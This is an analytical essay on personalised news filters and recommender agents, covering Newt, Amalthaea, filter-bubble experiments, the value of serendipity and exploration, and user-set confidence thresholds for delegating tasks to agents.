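- A filter can follow any criterion, including randomness. Teachers could ask for material that students find too difficult, and researchers for problems that have puzzled their colleagues.

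His answer about gems assumes that the better method can recognise a gem. A filter that learns only from its user's ratings has little evidence about subjects the user has never encountered, which is where chance is most useful. His comparison with trains is stronger, but it holds only if people keep walking once they have a train. His last answer is correct about what filters can do, but whether they do it depends on what designers build in and what users think to ask for.

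### Testing the premises

The idea that an agent shows only what the profile favours fits Newt better than Ringo, which could recommend a musician from a genre the user had never rated. Maes told Edge that she enjoyed brains and kidneys, which some Americans would find disgusting, and that Firefly's software could find her "taste-mates" and suggest restaurants she did not know. Those restaurants would probably serve the food she already liked, though.

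Collaborative filtering can also favour safe recommendations. In *The architecture of serendipity*, a blog post on news and chance discovery, Ethan Zuckerman reported his friend Nathan Kurz's argument that such systems predict ratings when they should find things people will love. Suppose similar users all gave one film four stars, while half gave another film five and half gave it two. The system recommends the first because its average is higher, although the second offers an even chance of a new favourite.

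Newt's users could train it on articles they had found themselves, so even they were not strictly limited to rating what the agent showed them. Readers also have other sources, but their own choices are not necessarily broader. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a study of YouTube, as saying that a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do.

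Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated people who sometimes took a recommendation and sometimes chose for themselves. They based the simulation on the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and retrained the recommender at regular intervals. In the final results, people who relied more on recommendations appeared to consume a wider range of things. But when the level of reliance was kept fixed, each person's range shrank over time under every recommender they tested.

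The recommender was probably not the only cause of the decline in diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues found that reliance on it mainly affected how diverse people's choices were at the start, and had little effect on the downward trend. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were their own past favourites, 40% were generally popular, and only 20% were unfamiliar. Those habits could narrow a person's choices with very little influence from a recommender. Real people may consider unfamiliar items more or less often than the simulation assumed.

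The argument also needs a baseline, because a reader without a learning agent still depends on somebody's selection. Zuckerman discussed a debate on this point between two law professors, Cass Sunstein and Eugene Volokh. Sunstein praised the daily newspaper for drawing readers into stories they did not know would interest them. Volokh replied that most newspapers were so politically slanted that they limited what their readers saw too.

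Zuckerman added that more choice may not help. He counted 23 links or page references on one printed front page of the *New York Times* and 315 content links on its website. Nobody would follow all 315, so online readers had to choose by their existing interests. He also cited a 2006 report that about 14,000 stories available from the front page of Google News covered only 24 events.

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) reports that a Dutch newspaper's recommender produced more diverse and more serendipitous lists than its editors did. A filter may therefore broaden the reading of someone who used to read only the front page, though it may narrow the reading of someone who used to browse widely.

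### One reader's range and everyone's

The range of one person's reading can grow while the range across all readers shrinks. Suppose one person reads about politics, another about sport, a third about music and a fourth about science. If a recommender then leads all four to read only about politics and sport, each person's range doubles from one subject to two, but the group's halves from four to two. Tunnel vision, in Maes's sense, concerns one reader, while Lanier worried about the group. He expected agents to have more in common with one another than people do, and so to become a new information bottleneck.

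*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes a two-week randomised experiment at an online retailer in which Lee and Hosanagar found the same combination. Collaborative filtering made each customer's purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse.

Claussen and colleagues ran a longer experiment on a major German news site. For more than 20 weeks, they randomly assigned visitors to see either the editors' order of articles or a version in which an algorithm could replace the fourth article on the homepage. The algorithm chose articles based on current popularity and the user's reading history. Clicks on that position rose by about 4%.

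Claussen and colleagues measured diversity with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each news category's share of one person's clicks. A higher score means narrower reading. Someone who divides their clicks equally between two categories scores 0.5, and someone who divides them 90 to 10 scores 0.82. On average, the algorithm narrowed individual reading. The effect appeared after a delay, grew as people made more visits, and was stronger for those whose reading was already narrow. The researchers attributed it mainly to the use of each person's own history and found that collaborative filtering contributed very little.

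This experiment is the best evidence here for the narrowing argument because it was randomised, followed the same people for months, and showed the pattern over time that a feedback loop would produce. However, it covered only one site, and clicks there do not show what people read elsewhere.

A test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten seems to contradict the claim that a learned filter narrows what its user sees. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, divided about 58,000 subscribers into two groups for 34 days. The newspaper's usual program ranked most of the articles in its mobile app by popularity, recency and past clicks. For one group, the researchers added a collaborative-filtering score that made up 20% of the total ranking score.

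The measure of diversity was the Gini index, which is 0 when every section of the newspaper gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a few sections get nearly everything.

| Measure | Usual ranking | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index, articles seen | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini index, articles clicked | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Different articles shown to the group per day | 142 | 245 |
| Average articles seen per reader over the test | 22.5 | 19.8 |

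Holzleitner and colleagues concluded that personalisation had made readers' exposure more diverse, but they calculated the Gini index and the number of different articles for each group as a whole. If an agent showed half its readers only politics and the other half only sport, the group's figures would still look balanced. The results show that more of the newspaper's articles reached at least one reader, but not whether any individual subscriber read more widely. The average subscriber saw 12% fewer articles.

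The German and Norwegian results can therefore both be right. The experiments also had different baselines. Claussen and colleagues tested an algorithm against editors, whereas Holzleitner and colleagues tested one automatic ranking against another that gave more weight to popularity. Thirty-four days may also have been too short for a delayed effect to appear.

Both teams counted news categories, and the choice of categories affects the result. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites a finding that bubbles look stronger when researchers divide items into finer categories. A count by newspaper section would miss how much a sports fan's reading has narrowed if he comes to read about only one football club. A reader could also get articles from every section that all share the same politics. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, also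 warns that diversity of categories or publishers is not ideological diversity, and that clicks are an incomplete measure of attention.

### From reading to opinions

Much of the later research concerns politics and uses the term "filter bubble", which Eli Pariser introduced in a 2011 book. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 empirical studies and found that researchers used the term for three different things. Some measured what a system showed, some what people consumed, and others what people preferred or believed. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered 129 studies and also found that measurement methods varied, as did the countries and platforms studied.

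Experiments on opinions have produced mixed results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is long enough to test how people react to a slanted selection but too short to test a feedback loop that develops over weeks.

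In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States news from a working recommender. When it favoured articles that matched people's politics, moderates became more polarised in their political positions. Their hostility to the other side, known as affective polarisation, did not increase. In Germany, a politically balanced selection reduced this hostility among moderates, compared with randomly chosen news, but increased it among people with extreme views.

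In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party allegiance or affective polarisation.

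Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is weak evidence for the narrowing argument, because they found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. A general slant can change opinions even if no profile limits users to their existing interests. The experiment is more useful as a test of the defence that people can always look elsewhere. Users followed conservative activists they had come across through the algorithm and kept following them after switching it off, so the algorithm had changed the sources they later chose to read.

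It also limits what researchers can conclude from earlier experiments that turned an algorithm off. One large study found no detectable effect on political attitudes when Facebook and Instagram users switched to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the algorithms could have had a lasting effect before the switch.

### When readers can change the filter

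Lanier complained that agents hid their users' profiles from them. He said that letting users edit the profiles would answer this complaint, but he thought a program with such an editor would no longer be an agent. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) studied a political news recommender that showed readers the interests and political leanings it had inferred and let them adjust the recommendations. These readers were more likely than people using an ordinary interface to realise that they were in a filter bubble. Most ended up with less extreme news, though some used the controls to get more extreme news.

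Many readers moved their settings from the far left or right to the centre, and the articles they saw then became less politically diverse. A preference for centrist articles can also narrow what a reader sees, because the reader may get very few articles from either side.

In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) tested a simpler intervention in a large field experiment on Facebook, prompting people to make an active choice about their news. This lastingly reduced the partisan slant of the news those people got on Facebook and brought it closer to their stated preferences. Some of the earlier slant evidently came from inertia, and a filter that learned from those people's feeds would have treated it as a preference.

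## Serendipity and deliberate randomness

A profile built from past choices holds no information about subjects its user has never come across. An agent can fill that gap only through exploration, which means showing some items that the profile does not favour. Sheth gave two reasons for building exploration into Newt. It might uncover an existing interest that the agent had missed. It would also help the agent keep up with changes in the user's interests, because the agent must search new places before it can find articles on a new interest. He thought earlier work on filtering had paid too little attention to exploration.

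People who saw demonstrations of Newt, especially those from newspapers, often asked how the program could allow for serendipity by recommending articles that readers would never have known to ask for.

### Accident and sagacity

Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of January 1754, which *Call to Adventure* (Melo, 2012) quotes at length. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they were not looking for. One prince worked out that a mule blind in its right eye had recently come along the road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left, where it was poorer.

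*Discovery Is Never by Chance* (André, schraefel and colleagues, 2009) keeps both parts of Walpole's idea. It defines serendipity as coming across unexpected information and then making an intellectual leap from it to an insight. The accident is of no use without the leap. For example, the chemists who first made copper phthalocyanine did not see its use, and years passed before anyone developed it into an important pigment.

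Readers of a morning news digest seldom make discoveries of that size, so a weaker definition suits a news filter better. Serendipity can mean finding something that is both unexpected and valuable to the user, and both qualities come in degrees. Nieman Lab's *I’m feeling lucky* (2014), an article about chance discovery in research and journalism, cites the researchers Stephann Makri and Ann Blandford, who consider how unexpected a find was, how much insight it took and how much value it brought.

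Serendipity is easily confused with three simpler things:

- **Randomness** is a way of choosing. The Digital Public Library of America ran a Twitter bot that picked a random noun and posted the first item its catalogue returned. Anyone might see anything, whether or not they had a use for it.
- **Novelty** means that the user has not seen the item before. Tomorrow's match report is new to a football fan, but it is exactly what he expects.
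- **Diversity** is a property of a whole selection. A list with one article each on politics, sport and music is diverse, even for a reader who follows all three.

If a football fan opened an article on soil chemistry by mistake and learned from it how to save his lawn, that would be serendipity. A programmer can measure randomness, novelty and diversity without asking the reader, but serendipity depends on how the reader judges the article.

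### Newt's competing profiles

Newt used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to explore. It keeps the best of its current solutions, discards the worst, and replaces them with altered copies of the best. In Newt, the solutions were profiles. *The Algorithm*, a chapter of the thesis that Maes's group put on the Web, describes an agent as a population of profiles, each searching a small area and serving a small part of the user's interests.

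Every profile has a fitness score. A new profile starts at 0.5, and its score rises or falls as the user rates the articles it supplied. Fitter profiles get to supply more articles. When the user asks for a new generation, Newt ranks the profiles by fitness and keeps those at the top. The retention rate, r, is the share it keeps:

new profiles = number of profiles × (1 − r)

With 20 profiles and a retention rate of 0.9, Newt keeps 18 and creates 2. With a rate of 0.4, it keeps 8 and creates 12. Newt is more likely to use fitter surviving profiles as parents.

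Some of the new profiles come from crossover, in which two parents exchange some of their fields. If one parent searches business newsgroups for "merger" and the other searches political newsgroups for "election", their offspring might search political newsgroups for "merger" and business newsgroups for "election". Either combination could find something useful, but crossover cannot introduce a newsgroup that neither parent searched.

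To mutate a profile, Newt copies a single parent profile, picks one of its newsgroups at random, and replaces it with another drawn at random from a shortlist of similar newsgroups that the parent doesn't already search. All the keywords stay the same, so the new profile can apply what its parent has learned to a different newsgroup.

To draw up the shortlists, Sheth compared the vocabulary of every pair of newsgroups in advance:

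similarity = sum over all words of (share of articles containing the word in one newsgroup × share containing it in the other)

If "market" appears in half the articles in one newsgroup and 40% of those in another, it adds 0.2 to their similarity.

Sheth stated that the system's serendipity was proportional to 1 − r and its stability to r. By that measure, an agent that creates 12 new profiles in each generation is six times as serendipitous as one that creates 2. But the formula only measures how much of the population is new, so "exploration" would be a more accurate name. It includes crossovers, which never reach a new newsgroup, and a profile that finds only dull articles counts as much as one that delights the reader.

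### Testing the "serendipity knob"

Sheth called the mutation rate a "serendipity knob" that users could turn up when they wanted to read about different things. To see where mutation led, he mutated each of several starting profiles over many generations and repeated the process many times. The figures below are the probabilities he gave for the newsgroups that came up most often at the end.

| Starting newsgroups | Most frequent newsgroups at the end |
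|---|---|
| Finance, investment, top business stories | Markets 0.24, mergers 0.19, economy 0.18, top sports stories 0.17, top business stories 0.14 |
| Top sports stories, baseball, other sport | Telecommunications 0.22, top sports stories 0.22, IBM 0.19, basketball 0.16, other sport 0.16 |
| International government, officials, top world stories | Eastern Europe 0.26, Iraq 0.19, politics 0.17, top world stories 0.17, economy 0.17 |

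The business profile mostly stayed with business and the economy, though it had a 0.17 chance of ending up in sport. The sports profile strayed much further from its subject. News about telecommunications and IBM made up about two-fifths of its results.

The similarity scores explain this. The main sports newsgroup scored 9.70 with the IBM newsgroup and 9.59 with telecommunications, but only 8.38 with baseball. The formula adds up shared words without rescaling, so a newsgroup whose articles are long and full of ordinary words will probably look similar to almost everything. The formula therefore seems to have led the sports fan to the telephone industry by accident. Someone might still have enjoyed the result, but nothing in the design made that likely.

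No reader, real or simulated, rated anything in this test, so the probabilities show only where the program went. Sheth nevertheless suggested that a user who liked the finance newsgroup had a 0.19 probability of also being interested in mergers. That interpretation would also imply that a baseball fan was more likely to be interested in telecommunications than in basketball.

In another test, he varied the retention rate. He simulated an agent with 20 profiles, mostly for business news, whose user's interest was gradually shifting to politics. In each generation, the fitness of the politics profiles rose by 1.5% and that of the others fell by 1.5%. With a retention rate of 0.9, the population changed slowly and smoothly. With lower rates, down to 0.4, it could change much faster, but erratically. Chance has more influence when Newt replaces 12 profiles at once than when it replaces 2.

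In this test of adaptation, Sheth switched off crossover and assumed that each new profile kept its parent's subject, so only new business and politics profiles could enter the population.

The last test combined ratings with the genetic algorithm. An agent with five profiles had to find news about the former Yugoslavia. Each profile began with the keyword "bosnia" and one international newsgroup chosen at random, and Newt created a new generation every three sessions. Recall (the share of relevant articles that the agent found) mostly stayed level within a generation and jumped when new profiles reached newsgroups with relevant articles. Precision (the share of the agent's selected articles that were relevant) sometimes dipped then, because the new profiles also brought in irrelevant articles, but it recovered over the next few sessions as the user rated the articles.

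Of the three tests, this test gives the best evidence that mutation did something useful, because ratings of articles that a profile had already found could not have moved it to a different newsgroup. However, the user had wanted news about Yugoslavia from the beginning, so the new profiles improved coverage of a known interest.

Sheth called the genetic algorithm a partial solution, since the only serendipity it could produce came from looking for the same keywords in other newsgroups. A baseball profile whose newsgroup mutated to telecommunications would still search for articles about baseball, and would rarely find any. The profile could take up a new subject only if the user liked one of those articles, because Newt would then add the article's other words to the profile.

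In a questionnaire, Sheth asked the volunteers who tried Newt whether their agents had surprised them with something from an unexpected category that they found really interesting. His summary of the answers covers the interface, the agents' explanations, the delay before ratings took effect, trust and privacy, but gives no result for surprise. The trial therefore offers no evidence that Newt produced serendipity for a real reader.

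### What exploration costs

When an agent includes an exploratory article, it leaves out a safer one. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, where exploiting means using what the agent has already learned.

Suppose an agent shows 20 articles a day, and the reader likes 60% of the articles that match the profile and 10% of the exploratory ones. If the agent never explores, the reader likes 20 × 0.6 = 12 articles a day. If two of the 20 are exploratory, the reader likes (18 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.1) = 11. Exploration therefore loses one liked article a day and produces one discovery, an exploratory article the reader likes, every five days. To make up for the loss, each discovery must lead to five more liked articles later.

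André and colleagues describe an agent called Max, which combined random words from different parts of its user's profile, sent them to a search engine and emailed the results. Over two months it sent 100 messages, of which 7 were interesting or valuable. A hit rate of 10% is realistic for this kind of search.

The five later articles must also add to the number the reader would have liked anyway. Each article on the newly discovered subject replaces one that the reader had a 60% chance of liking. If the reader likes 80% of the articles on the new subject, each one adds only 0.2 to the expected number of liked articles, so the agent has to show 25 of them to gain five.

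Exploration loses fewer liked articles as the profile gets worse. If the reader tires of the usual subjects and the normal hit rate falls to 30%, the two exploratory places lose only 0.4 liked articles a day, and each discovery has to lead to two more liked articles to make up for the loss. This supports Sheth's suggestion that an agent might create new generations more often when its user gives many negative ratings. He also proposed increasing the number of mutations when the user kept liking the results.

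The calculation's main weakness is that it treats all liked articles as equally valuable. A discovery that leads to a lifelong hobby is worth far more than five pleasant articles about the budget. But someone who uses the agent for only a week may never discover enough through exploration to make up for the articles they would have liked that it displaced.

### Choosing what to explore

Newt kept no record of newsgroups that earlier profiles had tried without success, so a mutation could easily send a new profile to one of them. Bandit algorithms keep such records. They take their name from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to decide whether to stay with the one that has paid best so far or learn more about the others.

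The simplest bandit algorithm picks the best option most of the time and a random one for, say, 10% of its choices. More selective versions favour options about which they have little evidence. A standard rule gives each subject this score and picks the highest:

score = share of articles liked + √(2 × ln(total articles shown) ÷ articles shown on this subject)

The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent shows more articles on the subject. After 150 articles, one reader's record might look like this:

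| Subject | Shown | Liked | Share liked | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Golf | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chess | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The next article will be about chess. The reader has liked fewer than a third of the ten chess articles so far, but ten is too few to be sure. The agent has tried enough golf articles to judge, and the reader liked few of them. If the reader keeps liking 30% of the chess articles, the agent will return to politics after about 17 more.

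That is a lot of chess for a reader who may not like it. A designer can reduce the bonus, or use evidence from similar readers so that no one person has to go through the whole experiment. The rule is also limited to subjects that someone has already put on its list.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) criticises the common assumption that more exploration remains desirable as long as a recommender's performance does not fall sharply. Designers usually control exploration with one setting for the whole system. The paper examines when further exploration stops being useful to users, which may happen well before accuracy drops sharply. In the calculation above, the 10% hit rate would fall as the reader used up the unfamiliar subjects that might appeal.

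### Amalthaea

Three years after Newt, another of Maes's students built a system that adjusted its own rate of exploration. *Amalthaea* (Moukas, 1997) describes a program that searched the Web and gave its user a digest of ten or twenty pages. The program contained two populations of smaller programs, which Moukas also called agents. Each filtering agent held a list of weighted keywords for a narrow part of the user's interests. Discovery agents took requests from the filtering agents and sent them to search engines.

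Amalthaea's filtering and discovery agents formed a small economy. When the user rated a page, the filtering agent that had proposed it and the discovery agent that had found it both gained or lost credit. Agents with plenty of credit reproduced, and those with little disappeared. When the system's overall fitness fell, Amalthaea replaced more agents in each generation to adapt faster. When fitness rose, it replaced fewer and explored slowly. Newt's users had to decide for themselves when to create a new generation.

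Unlike mutation in Newt, mutation in Amalthaea changed the keywords. It altered their weights at random and brought in a new word, either from a filtering agent that served a different interest or from a page the user had recently rated highly. This gave Amalthaea more ways to reach a new subject, but the new word always came from something already linked to the user, so the system mostly recombined existing interests.

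Amalthaea also used randomness in its internal market. Eighty percent of the time, discovery agents chose requests from the filtering agents that had earned them the most credit, and the rest of the time they chose at random. The random choices could reveal that a particular search engine was good for a particular interest, but they did not by themselves introduce new interests, because all the requests came from existing filtering agents.

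Moukas tested the system with seven people, who rated pages from 1 to 7. The system's confidence in a page differed from the user's rating by about 1.55 points on average. This error fell from around 2.5 points at the start of the trial to close to 0.5 by the end. The drop is good evidence of learning, but this measure counts a pleasant surprise as a mistake. If the system has almost no confidence in a page and the user loves it, the error is close to the maximum.

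There may have been many such cases. Moukas noted a high peak in the errors at around −6.5. He defined the error as the system's confidence minus the user's rating, so if he plotted it that way, users had given the top rating to pages to which the system had assigned almost no confidence. These pages could have been the surprises that Amalthaea needed, or ordinary pages that it scored badly before it had learned much.

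Moukas concluded that the randomness of evolution only partly achieved serendipity. He proposed combining Amalthaea with collaborative filtering, which could recommend subjects that none of the user's filtering agents covered. The agent could then choose among unfamiliar subjects based on what people with similar tastes had enjoyed.

### Surprise without random choices

An agent can also broaden a selection without using randomness. Topic diversification reorders a list of recommendations so that similar items do not crowd out everything else. One simple method repeatedly picks the item with the highest score, then lowers the score of each remaining item according to how much it resembles those already chosen.

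For example, suppose two politics articles score 0.90 and 0.85 and a sports article scores 0.70. The agent lists the top-scoring politics article first. The second politics article has a similarity of 0.9 to it, and the sports article has a similarity of 0.1. If the agent subtracts 0.3 times the similarity from each remaining score, the second politics article falls to 0.58 and the sports article to 0.67, so the agent lists the sports article second.

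The adjustment helps keep a neglected interest in view, and it does little harm to the list because every item on it already has a reasonable score. For the same reason, it is a poor way to find new interests. A subject that has never received credit in the profile will score too low to benefit.

Maes preferred to change how the agent presented its results. She told Edge that her group had built a personalised newspaper in two versions. In one, the agent showed only the articles it expected the reader to like. In the other, it highlighted those articles in the full newspaper. Readers of the second version could go straight to the highlights, including a short item on an inside page, and still come across everything else.

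The highlighted version also helps the agent learn. When someone reads an unmarked article, they reveal an interest the agent has missed, and the agent doesn't have to reserve any places for exploration. The surprises come from the newspaper's editors, who have chosen articles for a wide public.

But highlighting saves much less work than filtering. It suits a newspaper that someone could leaf through in half an hour. Highlighting a dozen messages among thousands on Usenet would leave the reader with almost as much to look through as before, unless the reader ignored everything unmarked and so used the highlights as a filter. Maes did not tell Edge how often people read the articles the agent left unmarked.

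### Whether anyone can plan an accident

Pek van Andel, who collected more than a thousand examples of serendipity, thought that designers could not create it deliberately. André and colleagues quote his argument that serendipity no longer deserves the name once he can plan or program it. Walpole's definition seems to support him, since it excludes finding what you are looking for.

André and colleagues replied by separating the accident from the sagacity. A computer can help with the accident by showing its user information they did not seek. The sagacity still has to come from the person, who must make a connection that nobody was specifically looking for. The researchers thought computers could help with sagacity too, for instance by suggesting reading that builds a person's expertise, so that more people can recognise a lucky find.

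The reply works because one person does the planning and another is surprised. A librarian can put an odd book on a display table hoping it will catch someone's eye, and the visitor who finds it useful is no less surprised. The reply also works when users turn up the serendipity knob themselves, because they know something unfamiliar is coming but not what it will be or whether it will matter to them.

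Van Andel's objection counts against any designer who promises serendipity. Programmers can guarantee that 10% of a list will be unfamiliar, but not that any of those items will be worth having. Melo asked whether designing for serendipity was an oxymoron, and settled on the more modest aim of encouraging it.

### Measuring whether it helps

Serendipity is hard to study because it is rare and people do not behave naturally when researchers try to produce it. André and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten students searched for information about buying a surfboard. The experimenters had planted a page useful for the students' coursework in the results. Nine students noticed it, but none stopped to read it. When the researchers asked eight of their colleagues to look back through their search histories, only two found a time when they had wandered off to something unexpected. Several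 of the others had thought of themselves as serendipitous and were surprised to find no examples.

In another of their studies, people judged 21% of their Web search results to be interesting but not highly relevant to the search. The researchers thought serendipity was most likely among these results. Pages that matched a person's browsing history were more likely to fall into this group. This suggests that a profile can help to choose the surprises, although the study measured interest and not whether it led to anything.

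The best way to find out whether users find a recommendation serendipitous is to ask them, but that is expensive, so researchers have tried using large language models as judges. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) compared the models' judgements with people's ratings in two datasets, one about shopping and one about films. The best method reached a correlation of just over 0.2, which the paper presents as a sign of potential. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's ratings, so on this evidence a language model is a poor substitute for asking the user.

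Many researchers measure the lists of recommendations instead. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested a recommender that let users control how much it explored. For people with longer histories, turning exploration on reduced the average similarity between items in a list from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised a score for unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73. The control therefore worked as intended, which Newt's tests did not establish for its knob. But these figures measure diversity and novelty, not whether users valued the unexpected items. The paper recommends the method as an added layer for exploration and does not claim that it is an accurate recommender by itself.

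*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a trial on 10% of the users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. A language model used each person's searches from the past 30 days to suggest up to 16 other interests the person might have. The system then found 40 items for each interest and mixed them with its usual candidates.

Compared with the existing recommender, two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%, while measures of use and engagement rose by between 0.07% and 0.3%. Novelty was almost certain to increase, since the designers had added a source of novel items. The small rise in engagement is more informative because, in the earlier calculation, exploration at first meant one fewer liked article a day, and here there was no sign of an overall loss. The researchers also found that once people had responded to a new interest,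 the rest of the system quickly picked it up, which is how a discovery can make up for an initial loss.

The language model had a better basis for its suggestions than Newt did. It could suggest camping equipment to someone who had searched for hiking boots, whereas Newt could only look for the same words elsewhere. However, such suggestions may be too sensible to surprise many people. The trial measured what people did on the app, so it cannot show how many of the new items they found both unexpected and valuable.

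Even a large rise in engagement would not show whether exploration helps. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on an online platform that ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The campaign changed what people looked at, and the recommender learned from their behaviour. After the campaign ended, it kept showing them a different mix of content, and they remained more engaged. The researchers suggest that platforms could use planned campaigns to discover hidden preferences, but they also describe the lasting rise in engagement as a way the campaign backfired. People may spend longer on a platform because they have found something they value or because it has become harder to stop using, and the engagement figures look the same in both cases.

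## Delegation and trust: when an agent should act or ask

A news filter can guess with little risk, because a reader who dislikes an unexpected article can skip it. Guessing is riskier for an agent that completes tasks. Delegation means handing a task to an agent that decides some of the details itself. The user always leaves some details for the agent to guess, because working out and writing down every one could take as long as doing the task.

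Suppose a user types "book me a cheap flight to Boston on Friday" and goes to lunch. The request does not settle:

- which airport to leave from, and whether a smaller airport near Boston will do
- which Friday, and by what time the user needs to arrive
- whether to buy a return ticket
- whether the trip might fall through, which would make a refundable ticket worth more
- whether the user has a suitcase to check in
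- how much discomfort the user will accept to save money, such as a very early start or a long wait between flights

Now suppose the agent finds three flights:

| Flight | Fare | Departs | Lands in | Suitcase | Refundable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | $90 | 5.40 a.m. | Providence | $45 extra | No |
| Morning | $150 | 10 a.m. | Boston | Included | No |
| Evening | $195 | 5 p.m. | Boston | Included | Yes |

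The dawn flight has the lowest fare, but if the user has a suitcase and takes a $30 bus from Providence to Boston, the total is $165, more than the morning flight. If there is a one-in-three chance that the trip will be cancelled, the refundable evening flight costs $130 on average. Any of the three could be the cheapest, depending on facts the user didn't give.

The agent can look for those facts in its user profile. If the user's last ten flights all left in mid-morning and landed in Boston, the morning flight looks right, although an employer may have paid for those flights and the user may be paying for this one. The agent can also use a default, such as one adult with no luggage, which is a designer's guess about people in general. Asking the user is usually the most accurate method, but an agent that asks about all six points leaves the user with much of the work.

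Maes told Edge that people should be careful with some tasks because the agent is "not perfect enough to delegate the whole task with satisfactory results". For the flight, the user could delegate the search and make the purchase themselves.

### What the user has to trust

Someone who delegates a booking needs to trust the agent's competence and loyalty. The agent must be able to find a suitable flight, and it must choose for the user rather than, for example, for an airline that pays its maker a commission. Making an agent ask when it is unsure helps prevent incompetent mistakes, such as booking the wrong Friday, but does little about disloyalty, because a disloyal agent could know exactly which flight suits the user and still book a more expensive one.

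A user who is willing to rely on an agent trusts it, and that trust is justified if the agent's record or design gives good reason for it. People can trust an agent too little or, as Maes complained to Rogers in 2025, too much.

Suppose booking the flight without help would take the user 25 minutes. Explaining the request to the agent takes 3 minutes and checking the result takes 2, so delegation saves 20. A user who distrusts the result and repeats the whole search spends 28 minutes, 3 more than without the agent. A user who checks nothing saves 22 minutes but may not notice that the agent booked a flight to Providence instead of the intended city.

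The time it takes to teach an agent gives people a sensible reason to delegate less than they could. If an agent saves 20 minutes a trip, someone who spends an hour teaching it their travel habits gets that hour back after three trips. For a person who flies once a year, that takes three years, and their habits may have changed by then.

### The "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds

Maes and Kozierok wanted agents to earn trust gradually. They accepted Shneiderman's argument that users would feel a loss of control and understanding if an agent were sophisticated and autonomous from the start. An agent that began with little ability and learned over weeks would give the user time to find out how it made decisions.

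The mail and calendar agents compared their confidence in each prediction with two thresholds, a lower one called "tell-me" and a higher one called "do-it". Below "tell-me", an agent made a suggestion only if the user asked to see one. Between the two thresholds, it suggested an action, which the user could accept or ignore. Above "do-it", it acted without asking. It kept a list of these actions, and the user could look through them and tell it not to repeat one.

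The user set both thresholds, and could set them differently for each kind of action. Maes and Kozierok suggested higher "do-it" thresholds for actions that were harder to reverse. For example, a user might choose these settings for mail:

| Action | Suggest above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| File in a folder | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Delete | 0.40 | 0.97 |

If the agent predicted "file" with a confidence of 0.92, it would file the message, but if it predicted "delete" with the same confidence, it would only suggest deleting it. At 0.47, it would only suggest either action.

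Users need some basis for choosing these numbers. Maes and Kozierok proposed showing them a graph of the agent's past predictions, marked right or wrong, with the confidence of each. A user could then set the "do-it" threshold above the confidence of nearly all the wrong predictions. A cartoon face in the corner of the screen showed what the agent was doing. It looked unsure when the agent's confidence in a guess was below the "tell-me" threshold, and surprised when the user rejected a suggestion. The University of Waterloo's *Intelligent Agents*, course notes that cover Maes's work, lists other ways to build trust, including letting users see the agent's model of them and tell it to forget things.

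In this design, how freely the agent can act depends on a record that the user has seen, so any trust that develops has a fair chance of being justified. The user can also stop short of letting the agent act and have it only make suggestions.

Rare tasks leave little record, though. If the user flies to Boston twice a year, the graph for flights will be almost empty. Good work on one task is also little evidence of ability at another. An agent that has filed 500 messages correctly has not shown that it can read the conditions on a plane ticket. The method therefore works best for frequent, minor tasks, where a mistake would do the least harm anyway.

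### Whom Newt's volunteers trusted

Sheth asked the volunteers who tried Newt whether they trusted their agents enough to rely on them for all their information needs. Those who understood what the agents did, and what they could and could not do, were very comfortable trusting them with some of their news, but those who could not make sense of the agents' behaviour had reservations. Sheth thought people had to understand an agent before they could trust it.

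He did not report how many of the nine fell into each group. The volunteers who already knew how text processing worked also got useful results sooner, so their trust may have come from those results rather than from their understanding.

Sheth had asked people about all of their information needs, and even those who understood Newt trusted it with only some of them. Justified trust should be limited in this way, to what a program can do well. Someone who knows that a program compares keywords will let it look for news about mergers, but not for satire.

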